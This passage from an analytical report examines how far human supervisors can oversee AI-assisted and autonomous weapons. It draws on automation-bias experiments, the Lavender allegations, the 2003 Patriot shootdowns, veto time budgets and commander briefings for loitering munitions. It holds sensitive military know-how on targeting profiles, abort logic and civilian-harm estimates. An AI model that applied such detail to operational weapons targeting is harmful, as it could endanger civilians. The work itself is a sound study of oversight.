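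To separate bias from aversion, Kahn and colleagues looked at AI advice in the easier rounds, where participants could check the aircraft against a guide. Cadets followed wrong advice in 20 of 516 rounds (3.9 per cent), and the public in 143 of 1,592 (9.0 per cent). When the advice was wrong, cadets followed it 8.3 per cent of the time and the public 18.2 per cent, after adjusting for differences between the groups. The two groups rejected correct advice about equally often, cadets in 44.4 per cent of all the easier rounds with AI advice and the public in 45.1 per cent.

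The figures for rejecting correct advice are probably too high, because they seem to include people who were right, received correct advice and sensibly kept their answer. The paper describes the rounds it counted as those in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. But 236 cadets had five easier rounds each, and four of the nine experimental conditions involved AI advice, which makes about 524 easier rounds with advice, whether or not the AI agreed with the cadet. The paper reports 516. The same calculation for the public gives 1,560, close to the reported 1,592. The finding about wrong advice is more reliable, because anyone who switched to a wrong answer must have started with the right one.

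It is less clear why the cadets did better. They averaged 77 per cent in the practice rounds, while the public averaged 52 per cent. The public were hardly better than guessing, so they had good reason to take advice. The adjusted rates allow for practice scores, but such a large difference is hard to correct for fully. The public also took the survey in 2022, three years before the cadets. Kahn and colleagues think military education helped but say they can't prove it. The result is encouraging about future officers, but it comes from a 12-minute survey with no lives at stake.

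### Whether reasons help

These experiments gave people advice without reasons. In the transparency experiments described earlier, accurate reasons and specific doubts helped students reject bad plans. Newer studies of explanations have had less encouraging results.

In *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (Nguyen, Mai Xuan and colleagues, 2026), 57 people with experience of AI checked 20 alerts about possible cyberattacks on drones. The detection software was right about 14 and wrong about six. One group saw only the software's verdicts, another had a dashboard of explanations, and a third could ask a language model about the same explanations.

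| | Verdict only | Dashboard | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the software | 74% | 86% | 89% |
| Correct decisions | 62% | 74% | 71% |
| Score for keeping a correct first judgment against wrong advice (0 to 1) | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.11 |

Explanations improved accuracy overall, but people gave up correct judgments much more often when the software was wrong. Someone who accepted every verdict would have scored 70 per cent, so much of the improvement could have come from people agreeing with the software more often. Participants gave up correct judgments most often with the language model, although they rated it slightly more useful than the dashboard. Similarly, *The Decision to Verify* (2026) cites an experiment in which explanations from ChatGPT made people less accurate when its answer was wrong.

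In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people whether used cars were overpriced, with advice from an AI that was right 75 per cent of the time. Written reasons raised acceptance of correct advice from 69.9 to 74.6 per cent. Rejection of wrong advice went from 40.0 to 37.7 per cent, a change that could easily be chance. People made more correct decisions, but the reasons didn't help them spot errors. The best-performing group was right 66.9 per cent of the time and would have reached 75 per cent by accepting all the advice.

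The AI based its advice on both photographs and written specifications, much as a weapon might combine a thermal camera with radar. Some participants also saw the AI's separate verdict from each source. When the two verdicts agreed, seeing them raised acceptance of correct advice from 70.8 to 80.0 per cent but cut rejection of wrong advice from 37.5 to 25.0 per cent. When the verdicts disagreed, seeing them made almost no difference.

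Mishra and colleagues chose the cars so that the AI was equally accurate whether or not its sources agreed. When a weapon's sensors agree, the system would normally be more likely to be right, but two sensors can share an error. A display that shows "camera and radar agree" should therefore also show how often the system is wrong when they do.

Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, found that showing people a chart of an AI's supposed ethnic bias had no significant effect on how much they relied on it. In the study, 48 non-experts made parole decisions with an AI whose recommendations were right half the time. They agreed with the AI 58.9 per cent of the time without the chart and 56.6 per cent with it, and their accuracy stayed near 60 per cent. The researchers had filled the charts with random numbers, so the charts could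 not help participants tell which recommendations were wrong.

The experiment's results are too close to chance to support its headline finding, that the charts made decisions fairer. The average gap in each person's accuracy between Black and white candidates was 26.6 percentage points without AI, 16.7 with it and 11.1 with the charts. But participants judged 8, 16 and 32 cases respectively, and smaller samples produce bigger gaps by chance. Daish and colleagues ran a simulation beforehand and judged that the unequal numbers wouldn't matter. Yet people who were 60 per cent accurate for both groups would show average gaps of about 27, 19 and 14 points by chance alone.

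Mishra and colleagues cite a meta-analysis which found that AI assistance improves people's performance, but that adding explanations brings no further improvement on average. They suggest that explanations often describe how a system reached its answer without giving people new evidence about the case. They also cite an experiment in which inconsistencies in the explanations made people rely less specifically on wrong answers. This fits the transparency experiments, where students could spot what the software had left out. Likewise, the explanation "long gun barrel at the front" is useful to an operator who can clearly see the front of the vehicle, but only makes the label more persuasive to one who can't.

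### Experts at their own work

Most of these participants had no experience of the job they were simulating. In *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025), nine studies found automation bias and four did not. Five of the nine used online workers on tasks in which they had no stake, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Two more tested experts on work that wasn't part of their job. The evidence for bias was much weaker when experts did something close to their real work, as they did in all four studies that found no bias.

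The survey's breakdown of its nine studies adds up to ten, so its count is slightly off. The pattern is still plausible, because experts know more and have more reason to care. It doesn't show which of these matters, or whether either would still help during a night shift with hundreds of recommendations. Ziadeh and Knoche also found that people rely on AI more when the evidence is mixed or incomplete, as it often is in targeting.

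People may also trust machines more on some questions than others. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of ethical military decisions, participants often doubted that a robot adviser understood morality, and none described following it blindly. Their accounts are weak evidence of how they would act, since few people would describe themselves as following a machine blindly. But an operator could distrust a machine's advice on whether to kill someone and still accept its identification of that person as a fighter, which may be enough to decide whether to kill them.

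### Judging first, contrary evidence and other remedies

*Show me the evidence* (2026) divides remedies for overreliance into those that get people to weigh the evidence themselves and those that help them understand the system and its reliability.

The simplest way to make people weigh the evidence is to have them judge first. Ziadeh and Knoche report that people rely on AI more when they see its recommendation before forming a view. Forming a view first leads to more appropriate reliance and more accurate decisions. But Holbrook's participants also judged first, and most still changed their judgment when the robot disagreed. Judging first probably helps only if people have good evidence for their judgment and can go back to that evidence.

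A weapon's display could outline a vehicle on the live video and withhold its label until the operator had recorded what they saw. The operator would still have the software's help in finding the vehicle, and could check the video again if the label surprised them. This would take extra seconds, which an operator watching a road may have.

Holbrook and colleagues suggest two similar measures: making people pause to think before the advice appears, and showing the advice only when they ask for it. Measures of this kind reduced overreliance in an experiment on planning healthy meals. Mishra and colleagues note that such measures also take more effort, so a tired crew may look for ways around them.

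Showing people contrary evidence has had mixed results. Ziadeh and Knoche report that in some studies it made people feel better informed and spend longer on the decision, while another study found only extra mental work. Mishra and colleagues describe an experiment in which a second opinion that disagreed with the AI made people rely on the AI less, whether or not it was right. People became more hesitant but no better at telling when it was right. With weapons, that hesitation may still be useful when a false attack is much worse than a missed target.

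Mishra and colleagues propose showing the separate results only when they conflict, along with how reliable the system is in such cases. An operator might read, "Camera: tank. Radar: truck. In tests, the system was wrong in four out of ten such cases." They haven't tested this version.

Making the software more accurate won't remove automation bias. A review that Kahn and colleagues cite found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. The software's few remaining errors are then harder to catch because operators have learned that checking is a waste of time. Militaries could counter this by planting false recommendations in exercises and recording how many each operator rejects. Without planted errors, a 98 per cent approval rate could mean either that the software is excellent or that the operator approves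 recommendations without checking them.

### Lavender and the 20-second review

All these remedies assume that the military wants its operators to check. The reports about Israel's Lavender system allege that the army required very little checking for a time.

The allegations come from *‘Lavender’*, an investigation by Abraham (2024) for +972 Magazine and its sister publication Local Call. Nover, in *Israel’s lethal AI*, describes the sources as anonymous Israeli intelligence officials. They said that in the first weeks of the war the army relied almost completely on the Lavender system, which marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. Officers allegedly had sweeping approval to adopt its lists and were not required to check thoroughly why it had chosen someone or to examine the raw intelligence.

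In a passage reproduced by Longreads (2024), one source said that people often acted only as a "rubber stamp". The source spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorizing a bombing, just to make sure the person was male. According to The Conversation, the investigation also described a system that alerted the military when people on the list went home, often to their families.

Kahn and colleagues dispute part of this, saying the reports that operators had only seconds to decide were probably incorrect. They cite a later Washington Post investigation. In their view, Lavender's use reflected the confidence levels that Israeli commanders accepted under their rules of engagement. On that account, the important decision was how much doubt to tolerate, which commanders had made before any reviewer saw a name.

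If the original allegations are right, automation bias also doesn't fully explain what happened. A reviewer who is ordered to accept a list may do so without believing it is accurate. Kahn and colleagues make this distinction, attributing errors from such instructions to the organization. Horowitz and Kahn describe a related problem in the Patriot missile accidents of 2003, where established practice favoured the automated settings.

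At an ordinary reading speed of about 240 words a minute, a reviewer can read 80 words in 20 seconds, enough for a name, an age, a score and a sentence or two of reasons. Twenty seconds is too short to examine the intelligence behind the score, compare it with another source or, if the case rests on a phone, find out who was carrying it. Checking that the target is male catches the error if the software flagged a woman, but not if it mistook a male civilian for a fighter.

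On a list of 37,000 people, each percentage point of error means 370 people wrongly marked. One reviewer spending 20 seconds on each name could finish the list in about 206 hours. If each name took an hour, 100 reviewers would need about 46 eight-hour days.

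## What a weapon must tell a supervisor who can only stop it

In supervised mode, the drone over the road attacks unless the supervisor stops it, so a supervisor needs different information from an operator who must approve each attack. "Turret and tracks visible" gives the operator a reason to approve, but it only encourages the supervisor not to intervene. Evidence against the attack, such as a trailer behind the vehicle or two cars beside it, is more likely to change the outcome.

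The supervisor also needs this information sooner. An unsure operator can withhold approval while the drone circles, but a supervisor who hesitates loses time to stop the attack. The system should therefore alert the supervisor as soon as it provisionally selects a target, even though it will later drop some of these targets by itself. This produces more alerts, and people start to ignore alerts when most of them require no action.

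### The shortest useful message

To stop an attack, a supervisor must know that it is coming, have a reason to stop it and have a working way to do so.

A supervisor who can only stop a weapon needs to know its next target and the time left to stop it. The countdown should end at the last moment when a stop command would work, which isn't always the moment of firing. Operators of Patriot, an American air defence system, can abort a missile in flight, according to Hawley (2017) in *Patriot Wars*. Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, had by then worked with Patriot and similar systems for more than 35 years. If the radio link is slow, the last chance to stop the weapon might come a second or two before firing.

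When a supervisor stops the weapon, it will usually be because of the main doubt about the target, or because friendly forces or civilians are present. If the system hasn't checked for friendly forces or civilians, the display should show "not checked", because the supervisor could take a blank to mean "none".

The supervisor also needs to know which mode is active, because doing nothing prevents an attack in one mode and permits it in another. Finally, the supervisor needs to know how to stop the weapon. They should be able to stop one attack without shutting down the whole system, and the display should confirm that the command worked.

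An invented message for an air defence battery might read:

> Automatic mode is on. This battery will fire at track 4 in 15 seconds. Track 4 is classed as a missile because it is descending fast towards this battery. The main doubt is that a landing jet could match this pattern. The battery has received no friend-or-foe reply. Two friendly jets are due on this route. To stop, press HOLD 4.

### A time budget

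Whether anyone could read those 43 words in time depends on how far away the system detects the threat. In this invented example, a radar detects a missile 30 kilometres away, flying at 600 metres a second, and the software identifies it immediately.

| | Seconds |
|---|---|
| Missile's flight time (30,000 m ÷ 600 m/s) | 50 |
| Minus the interceptor's flight time | 30 |
| Minus a safety margin | 5 |
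| Left for the supervisor | 15 |

At four words a second, a 60-word message would use up all 15 seconds. The message above takes almost 11, which leaves about four seconds to decide and press a button.

The supervisor's time shrinks much faster than the detection distance. If the radar detects a low-flying missile at 24 kilometres, the missile arrives in 40 seconds and the supervisor has five of those seconds, but if the radar detects it at 21 kilometres, the supervisor has no time at all.

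If six apparent missiles approached at once, the supervisor would have 2.5 seconds for each, enough to read ten words, such as "Track 4, 15 seconds, possible friendly jet. Press HOLD 4." Reading six such messages would take the whole 15 seconds. A single button to stop everything would be quicker, but if five of the six tracks were real missiles, it would let all five through. A better display would list the six tracks together and describe only the most doubtful one. Even that wouldn't help the supervisor catch an error the software was confident about.

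Most of the explanation therefore has to come before the watch begins. Supervisors need to learn which features make the system treat something as a missile, which friendly aircraft can share those features, and how often the system has raised false alarms in similar surroundings. They also need to know the day's friendly flight routes and what each command does in each mode. Their commander has to tell them beforehand whether to stop the weapon when in doubt, because nobody can weigh the harm of a false attack against the harm of a missed missile in 15 seconds.

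If supervisors have practised spotting a mistake, the message only has to name the problem, for example "Possible landing jet".

### The British Tornado

Patriot missile crews shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The Patriot system has a semi-automatic mode, in which an operator must authorize each engagement, and an automatic mode, in which the system fires unless an operator stops it. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, found that the operating protocol in Iraq was largely automatic and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software.

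The first aircraft was a Royal Air Force (RAF) Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait in the early hours of 23 March, local time. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarizes the RAF inquiry. As the Tornado began its descent, the Patriot crew saw the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, coming directly towards them. Patriot sent an "identification friend or foe" (IFF) signal and got no reply. The crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They fired, and both airmen died.

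The symbol meant only that the Tornado's flight path and missing IFF reply fitted the software's criteria. Those criteria were written for the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide rather than the known threat from Iraq, and were broad enough to fit a descending jet. The Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit did not show. The missile battery also hadn't loaded the codes for a second IFF check that all coalition aircraft used.

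The crew had little other information. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they reached headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery and couldn't see the wider air picture. The inquiry calls this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery was working apart from its headquarters.

The inquiry also found that if the crew had delayed firing, Patriot would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. Their training had taught them to react quickly and engage early, and had not focused on identifying false alarms. A note beside the symbol, such as "landing jets can match; label may change", would have given them a reason to wait, but they would also have needed permission to wait while an apparent missile flew at them.

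The inquiry's summary states that the crew launched the missile but doesn't give the firing mode, so the crew may have wrongly approved the launch rather than failed to veto it. US Central Command, which ran the war, concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and found no negligence, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

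### The US Navy F/A-18

According to Hawley, after the Tornado shootdown commanders left Patriot in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby. No launcher could then fire until someone had taken a second look and returned it to ready.

On 2 April, Patriot missiles destroyed a Navy F/A-18 near Karbala and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) gives Central Command's findings. One battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and notified a command centre, which labelled its path a missile track. Seconds later a second battery made the same mistake and concluded that the missile was heading for it. The matching reports made all three crews "increasingly confident", and the command centre ordered two launches. Central Command's summary did not explain what had caused the mistake.

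Hawley gives a different account, in which electromagnetic interference produced a false track on the radar and there was no missile. The tactical director at the battalion's command post ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare. The batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor used its own seeker to search for a missile and found the jet. An Army board recommended reprimanding the director for failing to abort the shot in flight, but Hawley thought this was unfair. Central Command said no disciplinary action was warranted.

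The two accounts imply different remedies. If Central Command was right, the crews needed to know whether the three reports were independent, since similar radars and software can share an error. If Hawley was right, the director needed a warning on the ready command, such as "launchers will fire in automatic mode". A designer can fix both problems, and both may have contributed.

### What the inquiries recommended

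The RAF inquiry recommended research into failures of the Tornado's IFF and closer coordination between airspace planners and the people who run operations. Its other published recommendations were about sharing its report and following up the American response. The commander who reviewed it added that crews should test every aircraft's IFF after take-off, and that the Tornado's cockpit should warn of every type of IFF failure. These measures would give the weapon better evidence but would not change what the weapon's crew sees.

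The Defense Science Board also wanted better IFF and more information sharing between air defence systems. It recommended giving Patriot operators more oversight and control, which would require new software, displays and training. It considered the automatic protocol suitable for heavy missile attacks but poorly suited to Iraq, where Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles amid some 41,000 coalition flights.

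Those numbers are another case of the base-rate problem. A supervisor deciding whether to stop an attack needs to know how often Patriot's engagements were mistaken. Two of the 11, or 18 per cent, were against friendly aircraft. The rate of mistaken shootdowns per flight, two in 41,000 or one in 20,500, makes the record look excellent because it also counts the flights Patriot did not engage.

Hawley reports that the Army afterwards accepted that Patriot could be wrong and taught trainees how to question its classifications. But the Army did not substantially lengthen training, and similar mistakes still occurred in tests of new software, especially when events did not follow the script.

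Crews on other systems still confuse returning jets with missiles. In December 2024, the crew of the cruiser USS Gettysburg mistook two Navy jets for anti-ship cruise missiles and fired at both, destroying one, Task & Purpose reported. Investigators blamed rapid missteps, rushed training and failed equipment, according to Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025).

### When a drone gives a false reason

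*Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* (Agrawal and Cleland-Huang, 2021) tested how well people understand explanations from autonomous drones searching for people in simulated emergency missions. Participants watched recordings of about 90 seconds, which froze after a drone explained its behaviour, and then answered questions. Seventy-eight online workers saw one recording each, and seven people with drone experience saw all five.

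In one recording, a drone mistook an object on the ground for a person and began tracking it. Five of the seven experts believed a person was there. Online workers got 23 per cent of the mission's status right, compared with 62.5 per cent in a recording where a drone correctly reported mist.

Since 87.5 per cent knew what the drone was doing, they hadn't simply missed the message. Most also checked its video or said they wanted to. But participants often complained of trouble recognizing objects in the video, so checking it may not have helped. A supervisor's display needs an image clear enough for the supervisor to see when the label is wrong.

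Two other recordings showed two drones reporting events at once, one of them falsely. With short explanations, 64 per cent of online workers followed both events, compared with 48 per cent with detailed ones. If the groups were about equal in size, each had roughly 16 people, so the difference is only two or three people. This is weak evidence for brevity, though it is consistent with the time-budget calculation.

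The interface left out detailed explanations when a drone was confident, and in the recording with short explanations, the interface treated the false report as confident. A weapon designed this way would give the supervisor the least help in catching its most confident errors.

Agrawal and Cleland-Huang show that experienced people can accept a false explanation even with the video beside it. They also conclude that explanations made automation bias worse, but their experiment can't establish this because no participants watched the drones without explanations.

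A different kind of alert worked well. When a drone needed someone to take control, an icon blinked and its status changed to "Needs Human Control". Six of the seven experts noticed the failure and said they would have taken over. The alert showed what they needed to do, and they didn't have to spot an error themselves. However, nobody in the study could intervene or was under attack.

### Too many alerts, too little happening

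A blinking icon gets attention when it is rare, but supervised weapons have to announce every attack. This encourages alert fatigue, the tendency to stop responding to warnings after many that needed no action. If a battery announces 200 targets during a campaign and the supervisor should stop two, doing nothing will be right 198 times, and each time makes the supervisor more likely to do nothing at the next alert.

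Designers can show routine announcements silently and save the alarm for a specific doubt, a friendly aircraft near the target, or a change of mode. They should also count how often the alarm sounds in exercises and how often anyone needs to act on it. False tracks add to the problem by making operators doubt what they see. *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of air defence systems, quotes a reporter who was with Patriot batteries in 2003 and described operators wondering whether the missiles on their screens were real.

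Long quiet watches cause the opposite problem. After the 2003 shootdowns, Major General Michael Vane asked the Army's researchers how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley answers that it is unrealistic to expect people who monitor automation to stay vigilant. They are slow to notice when something goes wrong, then slow to work out what is happening. They also lose the skills they would need to take over, because the machine normally does the work.

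More training helps if it includes difficult cases. Hawley criticizes the Army for drilling crews in fixed procedures, which left them as poor as the software at handling unusual situations. A display could also replay the last minute of a track's movement when an alert sounds, so a supervisor returning to the screen can see how the situation developed.

Mode confusion means being wrong about what the system will do in its current setting. The standby arrangement before the F/A-18 shootdown made this more likely, because an automatic weapon behaved for a while as though it needed approval. Once someone returned a launcher to ready, the weapon would again attack unless someone stopped it. A label such as "will fire unless stopped" is clearer than "auto", and everyone who can give orders needs to see it, including people at headquarters. If the communications link fails, the display must also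 show that the supervisor can no longer stop the weapon.

### Is a veto of a few seconds supervision?

Many weapons allow even less time than the invented battery. *Meaning-less Human Control* lists several short-range systems, including Goalkeeper and Pantsir-S1, with reported times of about six seconds from detection to firing in automatic mode. In six seconds, a supervisor could read 24 words and do nothing else. The paper questions whether anyone could deliberate over an attack in that time. It also argues that decades of gradual upgrades have led states to accept this minimal human role.

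Hawley, who supports highly automated missile defence, concedes much of this. In practice, decision makers may think little more than "a warm body" at the controls satisfies the requirement for human control. Hawley writes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automated.

Extra seconds help only if the supervisor has evidence to check. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute, but little evidence that would have made them hold fire. Requiring approval doesn't always prevent mistakes either. In January 2020 an Iranian crew with a Tor-M1 air defence system shot down a Ukrainian airliner, killing all 176 people aboard. *Meaning-less Human Control* reports that the operator had about ten seconds, couldn't reach superiors and had received warnings of incoming cruise missiles. According to the study, the system was probably in manual mode,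 since an airliner flies too differently from a cruise missile to meet the software's criteria for one.

The main argument for giving supervisors only a short time to veto is that waiting for approval would leave no defence against some attacks. Hawley notes that many ballistic missiles arriving together could overwhelm operators who tried to control each engagement closely. After the second shootdown, the Air Force barred Patriot from firing without its specific authorization. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for operators to get authorization, so the rule in effect took Patriot out of the war.

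Patriot had also done its main job. The Defense Science Board counted eight successes and one probable success against the nine ballistic missiles, none of which caused any damage. Such figures deserve some caution. According to official statistics after the 1991 Gulf War, Patriot destroyed 79 per cent of the Scuds fired at Saudi Arabia and 40 per cent of those fired at Israel, but a congressional report, cited in *Meaning-less Human Control*, found that it had downed fewer than 9 per cent of the Scuds launched.

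A narrow task isn't enough to make the short veto safe. Patriot's engineers adapted its automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Hawley considers that mode appropriate for Safeguard but not for Patriot, which intercepts missiles in lower, more crowded airspace, where it is much more likely to mistake a friendly jet or airliner for a target.

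A few seconds to veto an attack is therefore weak protection by itself. It is defensible as a last safeguard on a weapon that attacks only incoming missiles, in airspace that commanders have kept clear of aircraft, with a crew that knows the weapon's common mistakes. The drone attacks occupied vehicles on a road that civilians also use. Its targets usually move slowly enough that a commander could require human approval for each attack instead.

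## What must be explained before a weapon is sent to act alone

If the drone over the road attacks with nobody watching, an explanation of its choice of target comes too late to save the people in the vehicle. Wood (2024), in *Explainable AI in the military domain*, argues that for such weapons explanations "hold zero value during deployments". They still help engineers train the weapon or repair it after a mistake, but the commander's last chance to act on an explanation is before activation.

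The commander can't read the drone's reasons in advance. Wood, a philosopher, points out that its reasons for attacking a particular vehicle will depend on details such as the angle, the temperature and the light. A list of every combination would be too long to read, and a shortened list would leave out cases that might matter. But the commander can still learn how the drone behaves in a given kind of situation. Wood discusses an example from a UN study in which a drone maps a network of tunnels. Nobody can say exactly what it will do, because nobody knows what is in the tunnels, but people can know how it will respond to a dead end, for example.

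Weapons that act alone may already have killed people. *Без оператора і без зв’язку* (Шподарева, 2026), citing New Scientist, reports a Ukrainian developer's account of a trial about two years earlier in which drones found and hit targets by themselves after launch. *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (Tu.no, 2026), citing The New York Times, says Ukrainian investigators believe that AI chose the final target of a small Russian drone on 6 July 2026. The drone was heading for a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia but hit a wall, and the debris killed three civilians. According to *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (Katola, 2026), the wreckage contained unencrypted object-recognition code that investigators could still read. Such code can show what a drone was looking for, but not how often it misses or where it comes down when it does.

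### Briefing a commander on an anti-radar weapon

An anti-radar loitering weapon, such as the Harpy, circles over an area, listens for radio pulses that match a known type of radar and dives at the source. Wood gives anti-radar missiles as an example of weapons that need no AI, so there is no AI to explain, but the commander still needs a briefing. The entries below are invented.

| What the briefing covers | Entry for the anti-radar weapon |
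|---|---|
| Target profile | Pulses that match two types of enemy air-defence radar. The weapon senses nothing else. |
| Operating limits | A square of 10 by 10 kilometres, from 02:00 to 04:00. |
| Error rates and test conditions | It dived at the wrong source in 3 of 300 test flights. All were over desert, with few other transmitters. |
| Known failures | Some ships' radars have similar pulses. Buildings can reflect a signal and shift its apparent source. |
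| Behaviour when unsure | It keeps circling if the signal is weak or fits both a target and a known civilian radar. |
| Conditions for aborting | It breaks off if the signal stops more than five seconds before impact, then crashes in a marked empty field. |

"The weapon senses nothing else" is the most important entry. As Salmanowitz notes, some loitering weapons detect radars but can't recognize civilians or civilian objects beside them. Suppose the blast can kill anyone within 50 metres, an area of about 0.008 square kilometres. In farmland with 20 people per square kilometre, the commander should expect an average of about 0.16 people in that area. In a town with 5,000 per square kilometre, the commander should expect about 39. The weapon would behave the same way in both places. These averages are only a starting point, because people gather in buildings and a radar crew may park beside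 one.

The two-hour window also makes the commander's information less reliable. A photograph taken at launch may show an empty road, but the weapon could strike it almost two hours later. The commander therefore needs to know who normally uses the area between 02:00 and 04:00, and what might change that, such as an evacuation.

With an error rate of 1 per cent per weapon, a commander who launches 20 has an 18 per cent chance that at least one will dive at the wrong source, if their errors are independent. But if the error comes from a ship's radar that resembles a target, all 20 may make the same mistake. The desert tests provide little evidence of how often this would happen near a port.

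"Unsure" also needs a definition. This weapon keeps circling when a signal matches both a target and a known civilian radar. If a civilian radar is missing from the weapon's library, its signal might match only the target, and the weapon would then attack without classifying the signal as uncertain.

A commander can adjust more settings on weapons with more complicated target profiles. Wood (2026), in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, imagines an anti-tank weapon that uses radar, sound and ground vibration. It can tell tanks from cars but not from bulldozers or heavy farm machinery. A commander who knows this can keep it away from farmland and building sites, or send it at night, when farmers are unlikely to be out. The commander can also add a camera, or switch off the vibration sensor on soft ground, where it barely detects tanks.

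These are sensible precautions, but each depends on facts that someone has to check. For example, farmers may work through the night at harvest time. Switching off a sensor also changes the target profile, so error rates measured with every sensor running no longer apply. The briefing should give error rates for each combination of sensors the commander may choose, and forbid untested combinations.

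### What the machine can report and what the commander must justify

After an attack, the anti-radar weapon could accurately report that it had detected a matching signal at 03:12, inside the permitted area and time, and that none of the conditions for aborting applied. This shows that the attack followed the commander's settings, but not that the settings were reasonable. Only the commander can explain why the radar was worth destroying, why the area included a village, how many civilians they expected to harm and why they accepted that.

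Wood describes this division using Sean Welsh's distinction between the "policy loop", in which people set the rules a weapon follows, and the "firing loop", in which the weapon carries them out. Wood argues that people can have meaningful control through the policy loop alone. Amoroso and Tamburrini disagree and would rule out weapons that attack without further human involvement.

Wood compares the commander to a soldier who throws a grenade into a building from which enemies are firing. The soldier can't control where each fragment goes and knows that civilians may be inside, but is still responsible for throwing it. Likewise, a commander who sends out the anti-tank weapon knowing that it may hit a bulldozer has accepted that risk.

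This is persuasive when the commander did know. If the manufacturer found the bulldozer problem in testing and left it out of the briefing, the commander couldn't have accepted the risk or taken precautions against it. A written briefing therefore helps to settle who should answer for a mistake. The commander has to explain why they went ahead if the briefing contained the warning. Otherwise, the people who tested the weapon and wrote the briefing have to explain why it was left out.

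Some of the commander's judgment can go into the weapon's settings. Salmanowitz reports a proposal for operators to set a maximum acceptable level of civilian harm for each type of military objective. A weapon might then report that it held fire because too many civilians were nearby. But a person still has to choose the maximum and defend it, and the weapon has to be able to count people. An anti-radar weapon can't detect civilians, so its count would always be zero.

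Even a weapon that counts correctly can miss reasons for restraint. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (Wood and Rebera, 2026) gives the example of an enemy soldier who is bathing or enjoying the sunshine. The soldier may be a lawful target, but a person might still decide not to shoot. If a commander sends a weapon out alone, no person will have the chance to make that decision about anyone it finds.

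### Letting the explanation decide whether to fire

Salmanowitz suggested in 2018 that engineers could program a weapon to attack only if its explanation met certain criteria. On the drone over the road, one program might label a vehicle "tank" and another produce a heat map of the pixels that led to the label. The drone would attack only if most of the highlighted area lay on the vehicle. This check could catch a classifier that was recognizing the churned ground instead of the vehicle.

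Whether the check helps depends on how well it separates right labels from wrong ones. Suppose it blocks 70 per cent of the wrong flags and 10 per cent of the right ones. Applied to the invented detector from earlier, which flags military vehicles on two roads, it would have these results:

| | 5% military | 0.2% military |
|---|---|---|
| Right flags that pass | 4,275 of 4,750 | 171 of 190 |
| Wrong flags that pass | 570 of 1,900 | 599 of 1,996 |
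| Share of passing flags that are right, before the check | 71% | 9% |
| Share after the check | 88% | 22% |

The check helps, but on the quieter road more than three-quarters of the remaining flags are wrong. If the check blocked right and wrong flags equally often, the shares would stay at 71 and 9 per cent, however sensible the explanations looked. That could easily happen with an unfaithful method, since some heat maps barely change when testers randomize the network. Testers would have to measure the check's effect in the conditions of use, just as they measure the classifier's accuracy.

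An explanation can also be faithful and meet every criterion even though the attack it explains should never happen. "The pulses match an enemy radar inside the permitted area" would be true and complete even if the radar were next to a school and attacking it would endanger the children there.

Salmanowitz's check is therefore best used as an extra way to stop an attack, and passing it shouldn't relax any other limit. Engineers should also avoid training the classifier to pass the check, because it might learn to produce acceptable heat maps without becoming more accurate.

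Her idea of studying a weapon's explanations in simulations is more practical. Operators would use what they learned to decide which tasks to give the weapon, and investigators could trace problems caused by its autonomy to whoever made that decision. People would have time to question an explanation and run the simulation again.

### Wood's case for handlers

Wood argues in the 2024 paper that people who use weapons need predictability much more than explanations. A soldier has to know when a weapon will work and when it won't, but can often manage without knowing why. Wood compares opaque military AI to a combat dog. Nobody can inspect the dog's reasoning, but a handler who has trained with it for a long time can usually predict what it will do and recognize when it may misbehave.

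Wood's dog, Buddy, has at least six kinds of sniffing. One means he is looking for somewhere to go to the bathroom, and another means he knows food is near and wants to reach it before anyone stops him. Wood could tell a stranger that the food sniff is "faster and more frantic", but the stranger wouldn't know what Buddy's normal sniffing looks like. An animal psychologist might understand dogs in general better than Wood does but still be worse at predicting Buddy's behavior.

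Wood thinks explanations could even do harm if militaries treated them as a "check box" for permission to use a weapon. Commanders might assume that anyone who can read the explanations can run the system, or that training on one system is enough for another.

*AI, Trust, and Teaming* (Wood, July 2026) proposes a programme based on the analogy. Handlers would join while engineers were still training the system, see the data and the mistakes, and try to trick or break it. They would go with it on operations and help repair and retrain it afterwards. For an army, buying a finished system would be like buying a trained dog and expecting it to obey a stranger.

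Having handlers try to break the system is useful whatever one thinks of the analogy, because it finds failures that the manufacturer may not have looked for. The comparison with dogs is weaker for a weapon sent out alone. Buddy's sniffing warns Wood because Wood is standing next to him. Once an unsupervised drone is out of contact, its handler can't see any warning signs, so the handler must use everything they have learned about it beforehand, when deciding whether to launch and what limits to set on the mission.

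A handler's experience can also become outdated as soon as developers retrain the system. Wood and Rebera note that this may happen within weeks or months, before anyone has fully reviewed the previous version. Wood also accepts that one fault can spread through many networked weapons, whereas a dog's mistake usually doesn't spread to other dogs.

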